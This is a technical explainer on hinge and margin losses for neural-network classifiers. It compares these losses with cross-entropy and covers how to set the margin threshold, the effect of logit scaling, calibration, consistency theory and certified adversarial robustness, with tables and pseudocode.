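Weston and Watkins set the threshold to 2, and many later writers use 1. Vapnik and Blanz had derived the same method independently. *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification* (Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel, 2016) shows that the Weston-Watkins and Crammer-Singer losses start from the same differences between the correct score and each other score. Crammer and Singer take the largest violation of the threshold, while Weston and Watkins add the violations up. After comparing nine kinds of multi-class support vector machine, Doğan and colleagues recommended the sum, which gave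 good accuracy and trained comparatively fast.

The sum produces a gradient for every competitor within κ of the correct class, so the size of its gradient on the correct logit depends on the number of such competitors. At the start of training, when a network with 1,000 classes gives them all nearly the same logit, both forms raise the correct logit, but the gradient on it has magnitude 999 for the sum and 1 for the runner-up form. A value of λ that suits one form is therefore likely to be badly wrong for the other, unless the sum is divided by the number of competitors.

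A log-sum-exp is a compromise between the two. It replaces the maximum with a smooth version that includes every class but gives the most weight to the highest scores:

T · ln( 1 + sum over i other than y of exp((κ + Z_i − Z_y)/T) ).

As the temperature T approaches zero, this becomes the Crammer-Singer hinge. With T = 1 and κ = 0, it is exactly cross-entropy, as Berrada and colleagues point out for their own smoothed loss. Values of T between 0 and 1 give losses between the two. With T = 1 and a positive κ, the formula is cross-entropy computed as if the correct logit were κ lower than it is. This loss keeps increasing the margin on examples for longer than ordinary cross-entropy does, and it never stops completely.

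Zhu and colleagues tested a loss from this family. They subtracted a constant, rescaled the logits to a common size, and chose T from 0.1, 1 and 10. The loss had an average rank of 2.74, compared with 4.47 for cross-entropy and 8.74 for the Crammer-Singer loss. This is good evidence for the smooth form, although cross-entropy had no comparable parameter to tune.

### A hard corner or a soft one

Softplus can round off the corner where the hinge meets the floor, giving T · ln(1 + exp((κ + m)/T)). Wu, Liang and Shi (2026), in *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity*, use the two-class version for classifiers that combine data from several sensors. In terms of T, their bound on the gap between softplus and the hard hinge is T · ln 2, or about 0.69 at T = 1. The softplus loss has a continuous slope, which helps them guarantee fast convergence.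 That guarantee needs a convex objective, so it does not apply to training a deep network.

The gradient of the softplus hinge never reaches zero. The same is true of cross-entropy, which the softplus hinge equals for two classes when κ = 0 and T = 1. The hard hinge is the better choice if examples that already meet the margin should contribute no gradient.

Softplus smooths the corner where the loss reaches its floor, but the gradient still jumps when a different class becomes the runner-up. The log-sum-exp removes both the corner and the jump. The table compares the gradients for κ = 1 and T = 1 when the first class is correct.

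| Loss | Logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) | Logits (3.0, 1.5, −1.0) | Logits (2.0, 1.5, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−0.40, 0.37, 0.03) | (−0.19, 0.18, 0.01) | (−0.54, 0.28, 0.25) |
| Hinge on the runner-up | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Hinge summed over competitors | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−2, 1, 1) |
| Softplus on the runner-up | (−0.62, 0.62, 0) | (−0.38, 0.38, 0) | (−0.62, 0.62, 0) |
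| Log-sum-exp | (−0.64, 0.59, 0.05) | (−0.40, 0.37, 0.03) | (−0.76, 0.40, 0.36) |

It is not entirely clear how much smoothing matters in deep networks. Berrada and colleagues studied a loss related to the Crammer-Singer loss for top-5 classification, where a prediction counts as right if the correct class is among the five highest scores. Their network failed to train well on CIFAR-100 when the temperature was too low, but trained well at temperatures of 0.01 or more. They attributed the failure to the sparse gradient, which has at most two non-zero entries.

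A later experiment contradicts that explanation. *Stochastic smoothing of the top-K calibrated hinge loss for deep imbalanced classification* (2022) smooths a similar top-5 hinge by adding random noise to the scores and averaging. On CIFAR-100, the unsmoothed version reached a top-5 accuracy of 19.38 per cent, and the best smoothed version 94.46 per cent. But even with a lot of noise, only about 4 of the gradient's 100 entries were non-zero on average. It seems to be enough that each class near the cut-off has a fair chance of being updated at some point.

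Neither experiment tested the plain runner-up form, but it evidently can train a deep network. Kesidis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network using a hard maximum, with two non-zero gradient entries per example, and it classified 85 per cent of the test images correctly. The hard form is a reasonable first choice with ten classes, but the log-sum-exp is safer with hundreds or thousands.

### Sole loss or added term

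The margin loss can replace cross-entropy or join it as a regularisation term:

cross-entropy + λ · max(0, κ + m).

With λ = 0.5, the gradient for the original example is (−0.90, 0.87, 0.03). Below the threshold, the extra term makes the gradient larger in magnitude for the two leading classes, and cross-entropy still contributes a small gradient for the rest. Above the threshold, only the cross-entropy gradient remains.

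The margin term stops changing once the margin reaches κ, but cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits, so their sum loses the hinge's flat region. Stopping training at a chosen margin therefore needs the hinge alone, perhaps with weight decay. Adding the hinge to cross-entropy is suitable when the aim is to raise small margins and otherwise keep the behaviour of an ordinary classifier.

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives some practical support for mixing a margin loss with cross-entropy. Its main method penalises small distances to the decision boundary instead of small logit margins, and combining this penalty with cross-entropy in a weighted sum made training easier and faster. The ordinary hinge-loss baseline also included a small amount of cross-entropy.

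### Pseudocode

The added term takes a few lines. Here Z has one row of logits per example, and y holds the correct classes.

```
function margin_term(Z, y, kappa):
    for each row r of Z:
        correct   = Z[r, y[r]]
        rivals    = copy of Z[r] with entry y[r] set to minus infinity
        runner_up = max(rivals)
        term[r]   = max(0, kappa + runner_up - correct)
    return mean(term)

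loss = cross_entropy(Z, y) + lambda * margin_term(Z, y, kappa)
take a gradient step on the weights to lower loss
```

The mask value has to be minus infinity or a very large negative number. If it were zero and all the other logits were negative, the maximum would be zero and the margin would be wrong. The mask should be applied to a copy because cross-entropy needs the original logits. The gradient should flow through the runner-up as well as the correct logit, since otherwise the term would not directly lower the runner-up. To train a token's logit to fall below the highest of the others, one puts that token's index in `y` and swaps `runner_up` and `correct` in the line that computes the term. If the term is then added to cross-entropy, the cross-entropy needs its own labels, because the unwanted token is not a correct answer.

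The share of examples for which the term is positive is worth logging, because when it reaches zero, the term no longer affects the weights, whatever the value of λ.

### Hinge and cross-entropy in deep classifiers

On small images, networks trained with a hinge loss usually perform slightly worse than those trained with cross-entropy. *Learning Discriminative Features Via Weights-biased Softmax Loss* (2019) reports results for both losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows these results alongside those of the two experiments described above.

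| Source | Data | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* | MNIST | 99.4% | 99.2% (hinge with a little cross-entropy) |
| Kesidis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 86.70% | 85.49% (no floor, μ = 50) |
| *Learning Discriminative Features Via Weights-biased Softmax Loss* | CIFAR-10 | 90.95% | 90.09% (hinge) |
| *Learning Discriminative Features Via Weights-biased Softmax Loss* | CIFAR-100 | 67.26% | 67.10% (hinge) |

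The gaps range from 0.16 to 1.21 percentage points. Each is small enough that a different random start or better tuning might close it, but cross-entropy does better in all four comparisons.

The broadest comparison is the ranking by Zhu and colleagues, who used a two-layer network for four tabular datasets and a ResNet-18 for three image datasets. On top-1 accuracy, cross-entropy had an average rank of 4.71, the Weston-Watkins sum 7.67 and the Crammer-Singer loss 8.67. On top-5 accuracy, the sum did much better, with a rank of 5.55, while the Crammer-Singer loss stayed at 8.74. This fits the gradients, since of the two margin losses only the sum produces a gradient for competing classes below the runner-up.

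Two features of the test probably hurt the hinge. Six of the seven versions of each dataset had wrong labels, and the Crammer-Singer loss can fail to favour the most likely class when no class has a probability above one half. The threshold was also fixed at 0.1 and not tuned. Average ranks do not show how large the differences in accuracy were. The ranking is reasonable evidence against using the hinge alone on noisy data, but weak evidence about a tuned hinge on clean data.

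A theoretical result favors the hinge loss when there are only two classes. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) studies how fast the error rate approaches its lowest possible value as the training set grows. Networks trained with the hinge loss achieve the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, while two-class cross-entropy has a slower rate under the same assumptions. The paper attributes the difference to cross-entropy also making the network learn the exact probability of each class, which isn't needed to choose between them. The experiments above don't contradict this result because they all involve at least ten classes, where there is a choice of competing class.

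The most recent direct comparison is the least favourable to the hinge. In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) studied quantised networks, which store their weights in a few bits each to save memory and energy. Cheap or low-voltage memory sometimes flips a bit, and Yayla and Kumar argue that the logit margin determines whether the prediction stays the same. A modified hinge loss had already made networks with one-bit weights more tolerant of such errors. When Yayla and Kumar used it on networks with more bits per weight, accuracy was substantially lower than with cross-entropy, and in many cases training failed to converge. They attribute this to differences between the two kinds of network, including the activation functions, so the failure may not extend to full-precision networks.

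Yayla and Kumar also aimed for a larger logit margin, but built it into cross-entropy instead. At a bit error rate of 1 per cent, their loss improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent over standard cross-entropy.

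## Choosing the threshold

Carlini and Wagner call κ "confidence", but the probability that corresponds to a given logit margin depends on the number of classes. The size of the margin also depends on the scale of the network's logits.

### From κ to a probability

Suppose a class leads its runner-up by exactly κ in a network with K classes. The runner-up is then e^(−κ) times as probable as the top class, and no other competitor is more probable than the runner-up. The top probability is lowest when all K − 1 competitors tie. It comes close to its highest value when every class except the top two has almost no probability. It therefore lies between

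1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)) and 1/(1 + e^(−κ)).

For κ = 5, the upper limit is 0.993 for any number of classes. The lower limit is 0.993 for two classes, 0.943 for ten, and about 0.003 for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The table gives the lower limit, which is the probability that κ guarantees. The two-class column also gives the upper limit for any number of classes.

| κ | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes | 50,000 classes |
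|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.232 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.451 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.957 | 0.306 |
| 15 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |

To guarantee a probability p, κ has to be at least ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(K − 1). For p = 0.9 this gives 2.2 with two classes, 4.4 with ten, 9.1 with 1,000 and 13.0 with 50,000.

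The guarantee often greatly understates the winner's probability in a language model, because most tokens have logits well below the runner-up's. A lead of 5 makes the winner about 148 times as probable as the runner-up, however many classes there are. If a particular probability matters, the threshold can apply to the probability itself, as in some unlearning methods.

### Meeting any threshold by scaling

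The last layer of a network usually computes the logits as Z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the previous layer. As in a linear classifier, multiplying W and b by a positive constant a multiplies every logit margin by a and changes no prediction. This holds for each altered image x + δ as well as for each original x, so the rescaling leaves the adversarial examples and their distances from the originals unchanged.

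Suppose the network classifies every training example correctly, and the smallest logit margin among them is g. Multiplying the last layer by a = κ/g makes every margin at least κ, so the hinge loss is zero. For example, if g is 0.1, multiplying by 200 meets a threshold of 20. A network that separates its training data can therefore meet any threshold without becoming more robust.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use the same argument in reverse. A network's Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how much its logits can change per unit change of the input. Dividing the logits by this constant gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. They conclude that the hinge loss offers "no guarantees on margin" in an unconstrained network, meaning distance in input space.

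Training may do more than scale the logits, since gradient descent can also move the boundary. But the weights do grow in practice. When Béthune and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with cross-entropy, the spectral norm of the weights (the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector) grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed around 99 per cent.

Kesidis and colleagues also tested their two margin-trained networks on adversarial images. The attack was strong, changing pixels by up to 0.1, and used gradients from a third network. Although the two networks had training margins of at least 50 and 150, both classified only 10.08 per cent of these images correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Large logit margins on the training images evidently gave no protection against this attack.

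The scale also differs between networks that work about equally well. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a mean logit margin of 2.69 for a network trained with cross-entropy and 0.49 for the same kind of network trained with squared error. The softmax probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well in both. A threshold of 1 would be well below the average margin in the first network and about twice the average in the second. Defensive distillation changes the scale even more, inflating logits about a hundredfold.

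### Keeping the scale under control

Weight decay penalizes weight growth, but in a linear classifier it also ties κ to the decay coefficient. Writing the weights as κ times a new set of weights and factoring κ out of the objective shows that a threshold of κ with decay coefficient λ gives the same decisions as a threshold of 1 with coefficient κλ. Doubling κ therefore has the same effect on the decisions as doubling the weight decay. This relationship changes with depth. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, κ cancels out because multiplying both layers by √κ multiplies both the logits and the squared norm by κ.

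In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, Liu and Chan (2022) measured the effect of weight decay when training with cross-entropy. They attacked a fully connected network on MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.1, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031.

| Weight decay | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
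|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98.33% | 4.69% | 83.00% | 0.50% |
| 0.001 | 98.41% | 24.41% | 82.10% | 0.68% |
| 0.01 | 96.54% | 48.41% | 55.77% | 4.19% |
| 0.1 | 77.88% | 34.06% | not reported | not reported |

On MNIST, moderate weight decay greatly increased robustness and reduced accuracy by about two points. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by 27 points and left the network with almost no robustness. Liu and Chan also point out that a ResNet can lower its loss by scaling up the final layer alone, so weight decay has to cover that layer.

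Normalising the logits removes their overall scale. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* describes LogitNorm, which divides the logit vector by its length and by a temperature τ before computing cross-entropy. A margin loss can use the same normalised logits. The logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) have length 2.69, so with τ = 1 their margin of 0.5 becomes 0.19, and scaling up the last layer doesn't change it. With τ = 1, the margin cannot exceed √(K/(K − 1)) for K classes, or about 1.05 for ten classes. If κ is above this limit, the hinge never becomes flat.

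Normalisation also makes the margin depend on classes that don't affect the decision. *MixedNUTS* (2024) gives the example of the logits (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (−2, 1, 1.1). Both have a margin of 0.1, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation changes the margins to about 1.22 and 0.07. With 1,000 classes, the least likely ones affected the result so much that *MixedNUTS* used only the top 250 to compute the mean and variance.

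A more serious drawback is that normalised margins can lose all information about distance. If a two-class network always gives the second class a logit of 0, dividing by the length of the logit vector turns every positive first logit into 1. The margin is then 1 for every input on that side of the boundary, however close it is.

Milder methods limit the size of the logits without holding it at one value. Language-model training often includes a z-loss, which penalises the squared logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) instead keeps the norms of the weight matrices constant, which bounds the logits as long as the layer's inputs stay bounded. Either method can prevent the margin from reaching a high κ.

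Another option is to set the threshold relative to the network's current margins, as some forms of Q-learning do. *Caliber* (2026) adds noise to a model's scores to make the model harder to copy, and measures that noise in units of the median logit margin. Its reason is that a ResNet-50 can have margins ten times those of the smaller MobileNetV2. Similarly, κ could be half the median margin.

If κ is a fixed fraction of the median, such as half, multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the whole hinge term by that constant, so training can lower the term by shrinking the logits. Dividing the term by the median prevents this. If κ equals the median, about half the examples always have margins below it, so the term never reaches zero.

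There is some evidence that an adaptive threshold works better than a fixed one. The loss in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) requires less robustness on examples where the network is not yet robust enough. With a fixed margin, the networks performed worse overall, and they underfit unless trained with weaker data augmentation or a smaller required distance.

The most direct remedy is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, which grows when the last layer is scaled up. The network then cannot meet the threshold by scaling alone, and κ corresponds to a guaranteed distance in input space. Béthune and colleagues found that changing the hinge threshold in such networks traded clean accuracy against robustness. With a well-chosen threshold or cross-entropy temperature, a small network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 88.2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

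A tight Lipschitz bound makes a network less flexible. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) found in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* that too low a Lipschitz constant makes the decision boundary overly smooth. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, an earlier margin loss produced a nearly straight boundary when the required margin was too large. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that the limited complexity of Lipschitz-constrained networks makes a margin loss hard to minimise.

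This is consistent with Béthune and colleagues' result that any network can be rescaled to a Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing its decisions, because rescaling also shrinks the margins. A network with a tight bound can still have a complicated boundary, but it can't also have large margins on examples close to that boundary.

Liu and Chan penalised the gradient of each logit with respect to the input, which reduces sensitivity only around the training examples. Accuracy under attack rose to 87.56 per cent on MNIST and 16.37 per cent on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 97.50 and 69.78 per cent. This is a much better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than with weight decay, although the penalty needs one gradient computation per class.

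### Reading κ from a histogram

For an ordinary classifier, a practical first step is to train with the main loss alone and plot the logit margins on held-out data, because margins on the training data are often larger. Margins computed with the true labels are negative for misclassified examples. If 10 per cent of the margins are negative and another 25 per cent lie between 0 and 2, then κ = 2 would initially act on 35 per cent of the examples.

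As a rule of thumb, a reasonable first value of κ leaves between a quarter and a half of the examples with margins below it. One can then try half and double that value, and compare the runs on accuracy or on the distance an attack needs to succeed. The hinge loss should not be used to compare them because its value changes with κ.

The shape of the histogram matters as well as its median. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) plots margins for CIFAR-10 training images. After adversarial training, the histogram had two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of difficult images with margins near zero. A threshold between the peaks would act on the difficult images and not on most of the easy ones, whereas the median could fall inside either group.

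Replotting the histogram during training helps detect scaling. If all the margins grow by about the same factor while accuracy stays the same, the network is probably just enlarging its logits. Dividing each margin by the current median makes this easy to see, because the histogram then hardly changes from one plot to the next.

### Too small and too large

When κ is too small, almost every example's margin exceeds it within the first few epochs. A margin term added to another loss then has almost no effect, and a hinge loss used alone stops training early, possibly with the boundary still close to many examples.

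When κ is too large, the margin of almost every example stays below it. The hinge is then effectively a straight line, and its gradient doesn't depend on κ. A simple test is to repeat the run with the same random seed and double κ. If the accuracy curves coincide, κ is having no effect.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports both problems in a sweep over thresholds. The networks are designed so that changing every pixel by at most ε changes each logit by at most ε. A correct prediction with a margin above 2ε is therefore safe from every such change, and certified accuracy is the share of images with such a prediction. The sweep used CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255.

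An earlier training method for these networks used a hinge with a threshold of 80/255, or 10ε. At the end of training, only 1.62 per cent of the training images had margins above this threshold, and the share stayed below 2.5 per cent even after 4,000 epochs. The loss was in effect maximising the average margin, which can rise without making the difficult images any safer.

Some images could not meet the threshold of 80/255, which is about 0.31. The closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in the L∞ norm, and the limit on how fast the logits can change prevents two such images from both having margins above 0.21. This affects only images with a close neighbour in another class, so it does not explain why nearly all images fell short.

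Certified accuracy on the training images was highest with a threshold of about 6ε and fell at lower thresholds, although a margin just above 2ε would have been enough for certification. Zhang and colleagues traced this to a smooth approximation used early in training, which let the Lipschitz constant reach as high as about 568. Images could then pass a small threshold while still close to the boundary, and the hinge stopped pushing them away. This is the scale problem within a single run, since the same κ corresponds to a much smaller distance from the boundary early in training than at the end.

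Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by adding cross-entropy, whose weight shrank as the approximation became exact. They also capped the hinge so that misclassified images no longer contributed to its gradient. After these changes, the best threshold for the training images moved close to 2ε, and the best certified accuracy on those images rose by 10 points. On test images, certified accuracy rose from 33.30 to 40.06 per cent and stayed above 39 per cent for every threshold from 5ε to 8ε, so the exact threshold mattered little. These multiples of ε apply only to networks with the same bound on sensitivity.

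Omitting the threshold causes a related problem. Lai and colleagues examined a regularisation term that subtracts γ times the logit margin from cross-entropy when the margin is positive. The term's gradient jumps at the decision boundary, from zero for a misclassified example to full size for a barely correct one, and can dominate the cross-entropy gradient.

### How the threshold and the weight interact

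The term λ · max(0, κ + m), where m is the runner-up's logit minus the correct one, pushes every example whose correct logit leads by less than the threshold κ, and λ sets how hard it pushes each one. If raising κ increases the share of these examples from 20 to 60 per cent, the term pushes three times as many examples with the same λ. A fair comparison between thresholds therefore requires retuning λ for each.

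λ can also decide whether the margin ever reaches κ. This happens when the two parts of the loss disagree, for instance when cross-entropy favours one class and the margin term another. With two classes, let d be the lead of the class that the margin term favours. The total loss is

ln(1 + e^d) + λ · max(0, κ − d).

Below the threshold, cross-entropy pushes the lead d down with a force of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and the margin term pushes it up with a force of λ. These forces balance at d = 0 for λ = 0.5 and at about d = 2.2 for λ = 0.9. With κ = 5, the lead reaches the threshold only if λ is at least 0.993. If λ is smaller, raising κ has no effect, and only a larger λ increases the lead.

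Some code divides the margin by the threshold and uses max(0, 1 + m/κ), as Zhang and colleagues did before capping the loss. The slope is then 1/κ, so doubling κ halves the gradient from each example that was already below the threshold. λ must also double to keep that gradient constant.

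## Effects on calibration and on ambiguous examples

A hinge loss applies the same threshold κ to every example, whether the correct class is almost certain or slightly more likely than the others. This causes harm only when people use the softmax outputs as probabilities or when several classes are plausible for the same input.

### Why the probabilities come out wrong

Suppose that inputs of some kind belong to the first of two classes with probability p, and that a network gives this class a lead of m logits. The expected hinge loss weights the loss for each possible label by the label's probability:

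p · max(0, κ − m) + (1 − p) · max(0, κ + m).

For a lead m between −κ and κ, the expected loss is κ + (1 − 2p)m, where p is the fraction of examples labelled with the first class. This falls as m grows whenever p is above one half. Past κ, the loss on first-class examples is zero while the loss on second-class examples keeps growing, so the expected loss rises. The minimum is therefore at m = κ whether p is 0.51 or 0.99.

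With κ = 1, softmax turns this lead into a probability of 0.73 in both cases, which is far too high for p = 0.51 and far too low for p = 0.99. With κ = 5, it gives 0.993 in both cases. The expected cross-entropy is lowest at a lead of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.04 for p = 0.51 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. Softmax turns these leads back into 0.51 and 0.99.

A loss is a strictly proper scoring rule if only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Cross-entropy has this property, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) note in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, but the hinge loss does not. A real network can't fit each input separately, so its margins still vary after hinge training and carry some information about confidence, but the loss does not make them correspond to probabilities.

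The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped into bins, often 15, by confidence, which is the probability of the top class. Each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, and the ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A bin with an average confidence of 90 per cent and an accuracy of 80 per cent has a gap of 10 points.

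A network can have a low ECE and still be useless. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 10 per cent on every input has an ECE of zero. Horowitz and Gal also point out that ECE depends on the choice of bins, and that overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

### Three classes without a majority

With two classes, the hinge at least finds the more likely one. With three or more, the Crammer-Singer hinge can fail even at that. Suppose an input belongs to three classes with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Start from a three-way tie and raise the first score by m, up to κ. The loss is κ − m if the first class turns out to be correct, and κ + m if either of the others does. The expected loss is

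0.40(κ − m) + 0.60(κ + m) = κ + 0.2m.

Raising the score of the most likely class therefore gives a higher expected loss than the tie. If that class had a probability of 0.60, a lead of m would give an expected loss of κ − 0.2m, so the full lead of κ would be best.

If no class has a probability above one half, no other set of scores gives a lower average loss than the tie, where the loss is κ. Let g be the highest-scoring class's lead over the runner-up. The loss is at least κ − g if the highest-scoring class is correct and at least κ + g if any other class is. Since the highest-scoring class is correct with a probability of at most one half, the average loss is at least κ.

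Always choosing the first class gives the lowest possible error rate here, 60 per cent. Choosing at random among the three classes is wrong about 67 per cent of the time, and always choosing the third is wrong 75 per cent of the time. When the classes tie, small chance differences in training determine which one the model chooses.

A loss is consistent if driving its expected value to the minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum, whatever the data distribution. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, proved that the Crammer-Singer hinge is not consistent. They represented each set of scores by the losses it gives, with one coordinate for each possible correct class. For κ = 1, a three-way tie is the point (1, 1, 1), which minimizes the expected loss when the class probabilities are (0, ½, ½), (½, 0, ½) or (½, ½, 0). No class is among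 the most likely in all three cases, so no rule for predicting a class from the scores can be right in all of them.

Tewari and Bartlett also showed that smoothing the hinge's corner does not help as long as the loss compares the correct class only with the runner-up, so applying softplus to that comparison is not a remedy. The table shows the results of several losses for class probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, with κ = 1. The third score is set to 0 because only differences between scores matter.

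| Loss | Scores with the lowest expected loss | Top class |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0.47, 0.34, 0) | First |
| Hinge or softplus on the runner-up | (0, 0, 0) | Three-way tie |
| Hinge summed over competitors | (1, 1, 0) | First and second tie |
| Squared hinge summed over competitors | (0.23, 0.17, 0) | First |
| Hinge on the runner-up, capped at κ | (1, 0, 0), or any larger lead | First |

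The Weston-Watkins sum rules out the third class but cannot separate the other two. According to Tewari and Bartlett, squaring each of its terms makes it consistent. The log-sum-exp form also favours the most likely class at any temperature above zero. It is smooth at a tie, so moving some score from the less likely of two tied classes to the more likely one always lowers the expected loss. The resulting lead can be tiny when the temperature is low.

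The cap in the last row is one of two repairs that Liu (2007) proposed in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*. The other adds bounded constraints to the training problem. With a cap at κ, an example of the second or third class has loss κ however far the first class leads, so the expected loss becomes κ − 0.4m and is lowest at the full lead. However, misclassified examples then have no gradient, so training cannot easily correct them.

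### When ambiguity matters little

The failure can occur only on inputs for which no class has a probability above one half. A dataset of clearly written, carefully labeled digits contains few such inputs. Heavy label noise or very similar classes can produce many. In ordinary text, several next words are often plausible and none has a probability above one half.

When a classifier can separate the classes perfectly, a loss's inconsistency may not matter. *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* describes a sequence of linearly separable data sources on which the error of Crammer-Singer training goes to zero. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, summarises that paper's experiments as showing that such a loss can do significantly better than a consistent one. This can happen because consistency concerns the choice among all possible classifiers,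 and a linear model can represent only some of them.

### The worst point near an input

Adversarial training replaces the loss on an example with the highest loss at any point within a distance γ of it. Ideally, minimising this worst-case loss would also minimise the robust error, the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong under some change of size γ or less. Most of the theory covers two classes, where the worst-case hinge loss is not consistent (minimising it does not guarantee the lowest robust error), even though the ordinary hinge loss is consistent for ordinary error.

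*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) studies linear classifiers with a weight vector of length 1, so that the size of the score equals the input's distance to the boundary. If an input belongs to each class half the time and its score is more than γ from zero, the classifier is wrong for one of the two labels, and the robust error is one half. If the score is within γ of zero, an attacker who can move the input by γ can make the classifier wrong for either label, and the robust error is 1. But a score of zero, where the robust error is highest, minimises the expected value of any convex loss (one whose graph never bends downwards) on this input.

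They illustrated this with a linear classifier on points in a plane. After training with a hinge loss, 10.4 per cent of the points lay within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 1.2 per cent after training with a ramp loss, which is a hinge with a cap. However, the hinge loss gave the lower ordinary error. Convex losses can still work if every input's class probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from one half.

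In this literature, a loss is "calibrated" if minimising it at each single input also minimises the error there. This is unrelated to whether predicted probabilities are accurate. Bao and colleagues initially stated that calibration guarantees consistency, but withdrew the statement after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. Awasthi and colleagues also extended the negative result on convex losses to small neural networks with one hidden layer, and proved that no continuous loss is consistent in their setting without assumptions about the data. The ramp loss is consistent under certain conditions, including that some classifier in the chosen family reaches the best attainable value of the loss.

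Later work let the classifier be any function and found a simpler test. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) characterised exactly which losses are consistent for every distribution. In the form given in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), a loss passes the test if, for an input whose two labels are equally likely, some score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. The hinge fails because its lowest expected loss is κ, the same as at zero. A hinge capped at κ passes because a score of κ gives a loss of 0 for one label and κ for the other, an average of κ/2, compared with κ at zero.

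Two-class cross-entropy also fails, because its lowest value at even odds is ln 2, which is again its value at zero. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) had already ruled out every convex margin loss. These theorems therefore give no reason to choose cross-entropy over the hinge for adversarial training with two classes.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls the failures "rather atypical". If the data have a probability density and the most robust classifier is essentially unique, a convex loss can still be consistent for those data.

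Consistency concerns only the limit in which training reaches the minimum loss. Zhong studied bounds that also apply before that point, which limit how far a classifier's error can be from the best in its family, given how far its training loss is from the best. Zhong showed that, under mild assumptions about the family, no informative bound for worst-case convex losses can hold for all distributions. A low worst-case hinge loss is therefore no substitute for measuring robust error directly. Informative bounds do exist for the ramp loss.

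### A hinge that limits confidence

Cross-entropy often causes overconfidence by enlarging the logits, and the same kind of expression can also counter this. Label smoothing, an older remedy, changes the target probability for the correct class from 1 to 1 − α + α/K, where K is the number of classes, and every other target from 0 to α/K. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for α.

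Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, showed that label smoothing approximately adds a linear penalty on the gap between the top logit and each other logit. The penalty pushes every gap towards zero, including gaps that are already small. They replaced it with a penalty that starts only above a limit M:

cross-entropy + λ · sum over i of max(0, (max over j of Z_j) − Z_i − M).

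The logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) have gaps of 0, 0.5 and 3.0 below the top score. Only the last gap exceeds the limit M = 2, so the sum is 3.0 − 2 = 1.0, and a gradient step on this term lowers the first logit and raises the third. The term does not use the label. It shrinks gaps that are too large, unlike a margin loss for training, which enlarges those that are too small. Liu and colleagues derived it from label smoothing and cite neither Carlini and Wagner nor Crammer and Singer.

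They fixed λ at 0.1 and used validation data to choose M, which was 6 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. If no gap exceeds M, the top probability is at most 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−M)), or 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and 0.991 for Tiny-ImageNet. The penalty is soft, so a network can exceed these values.

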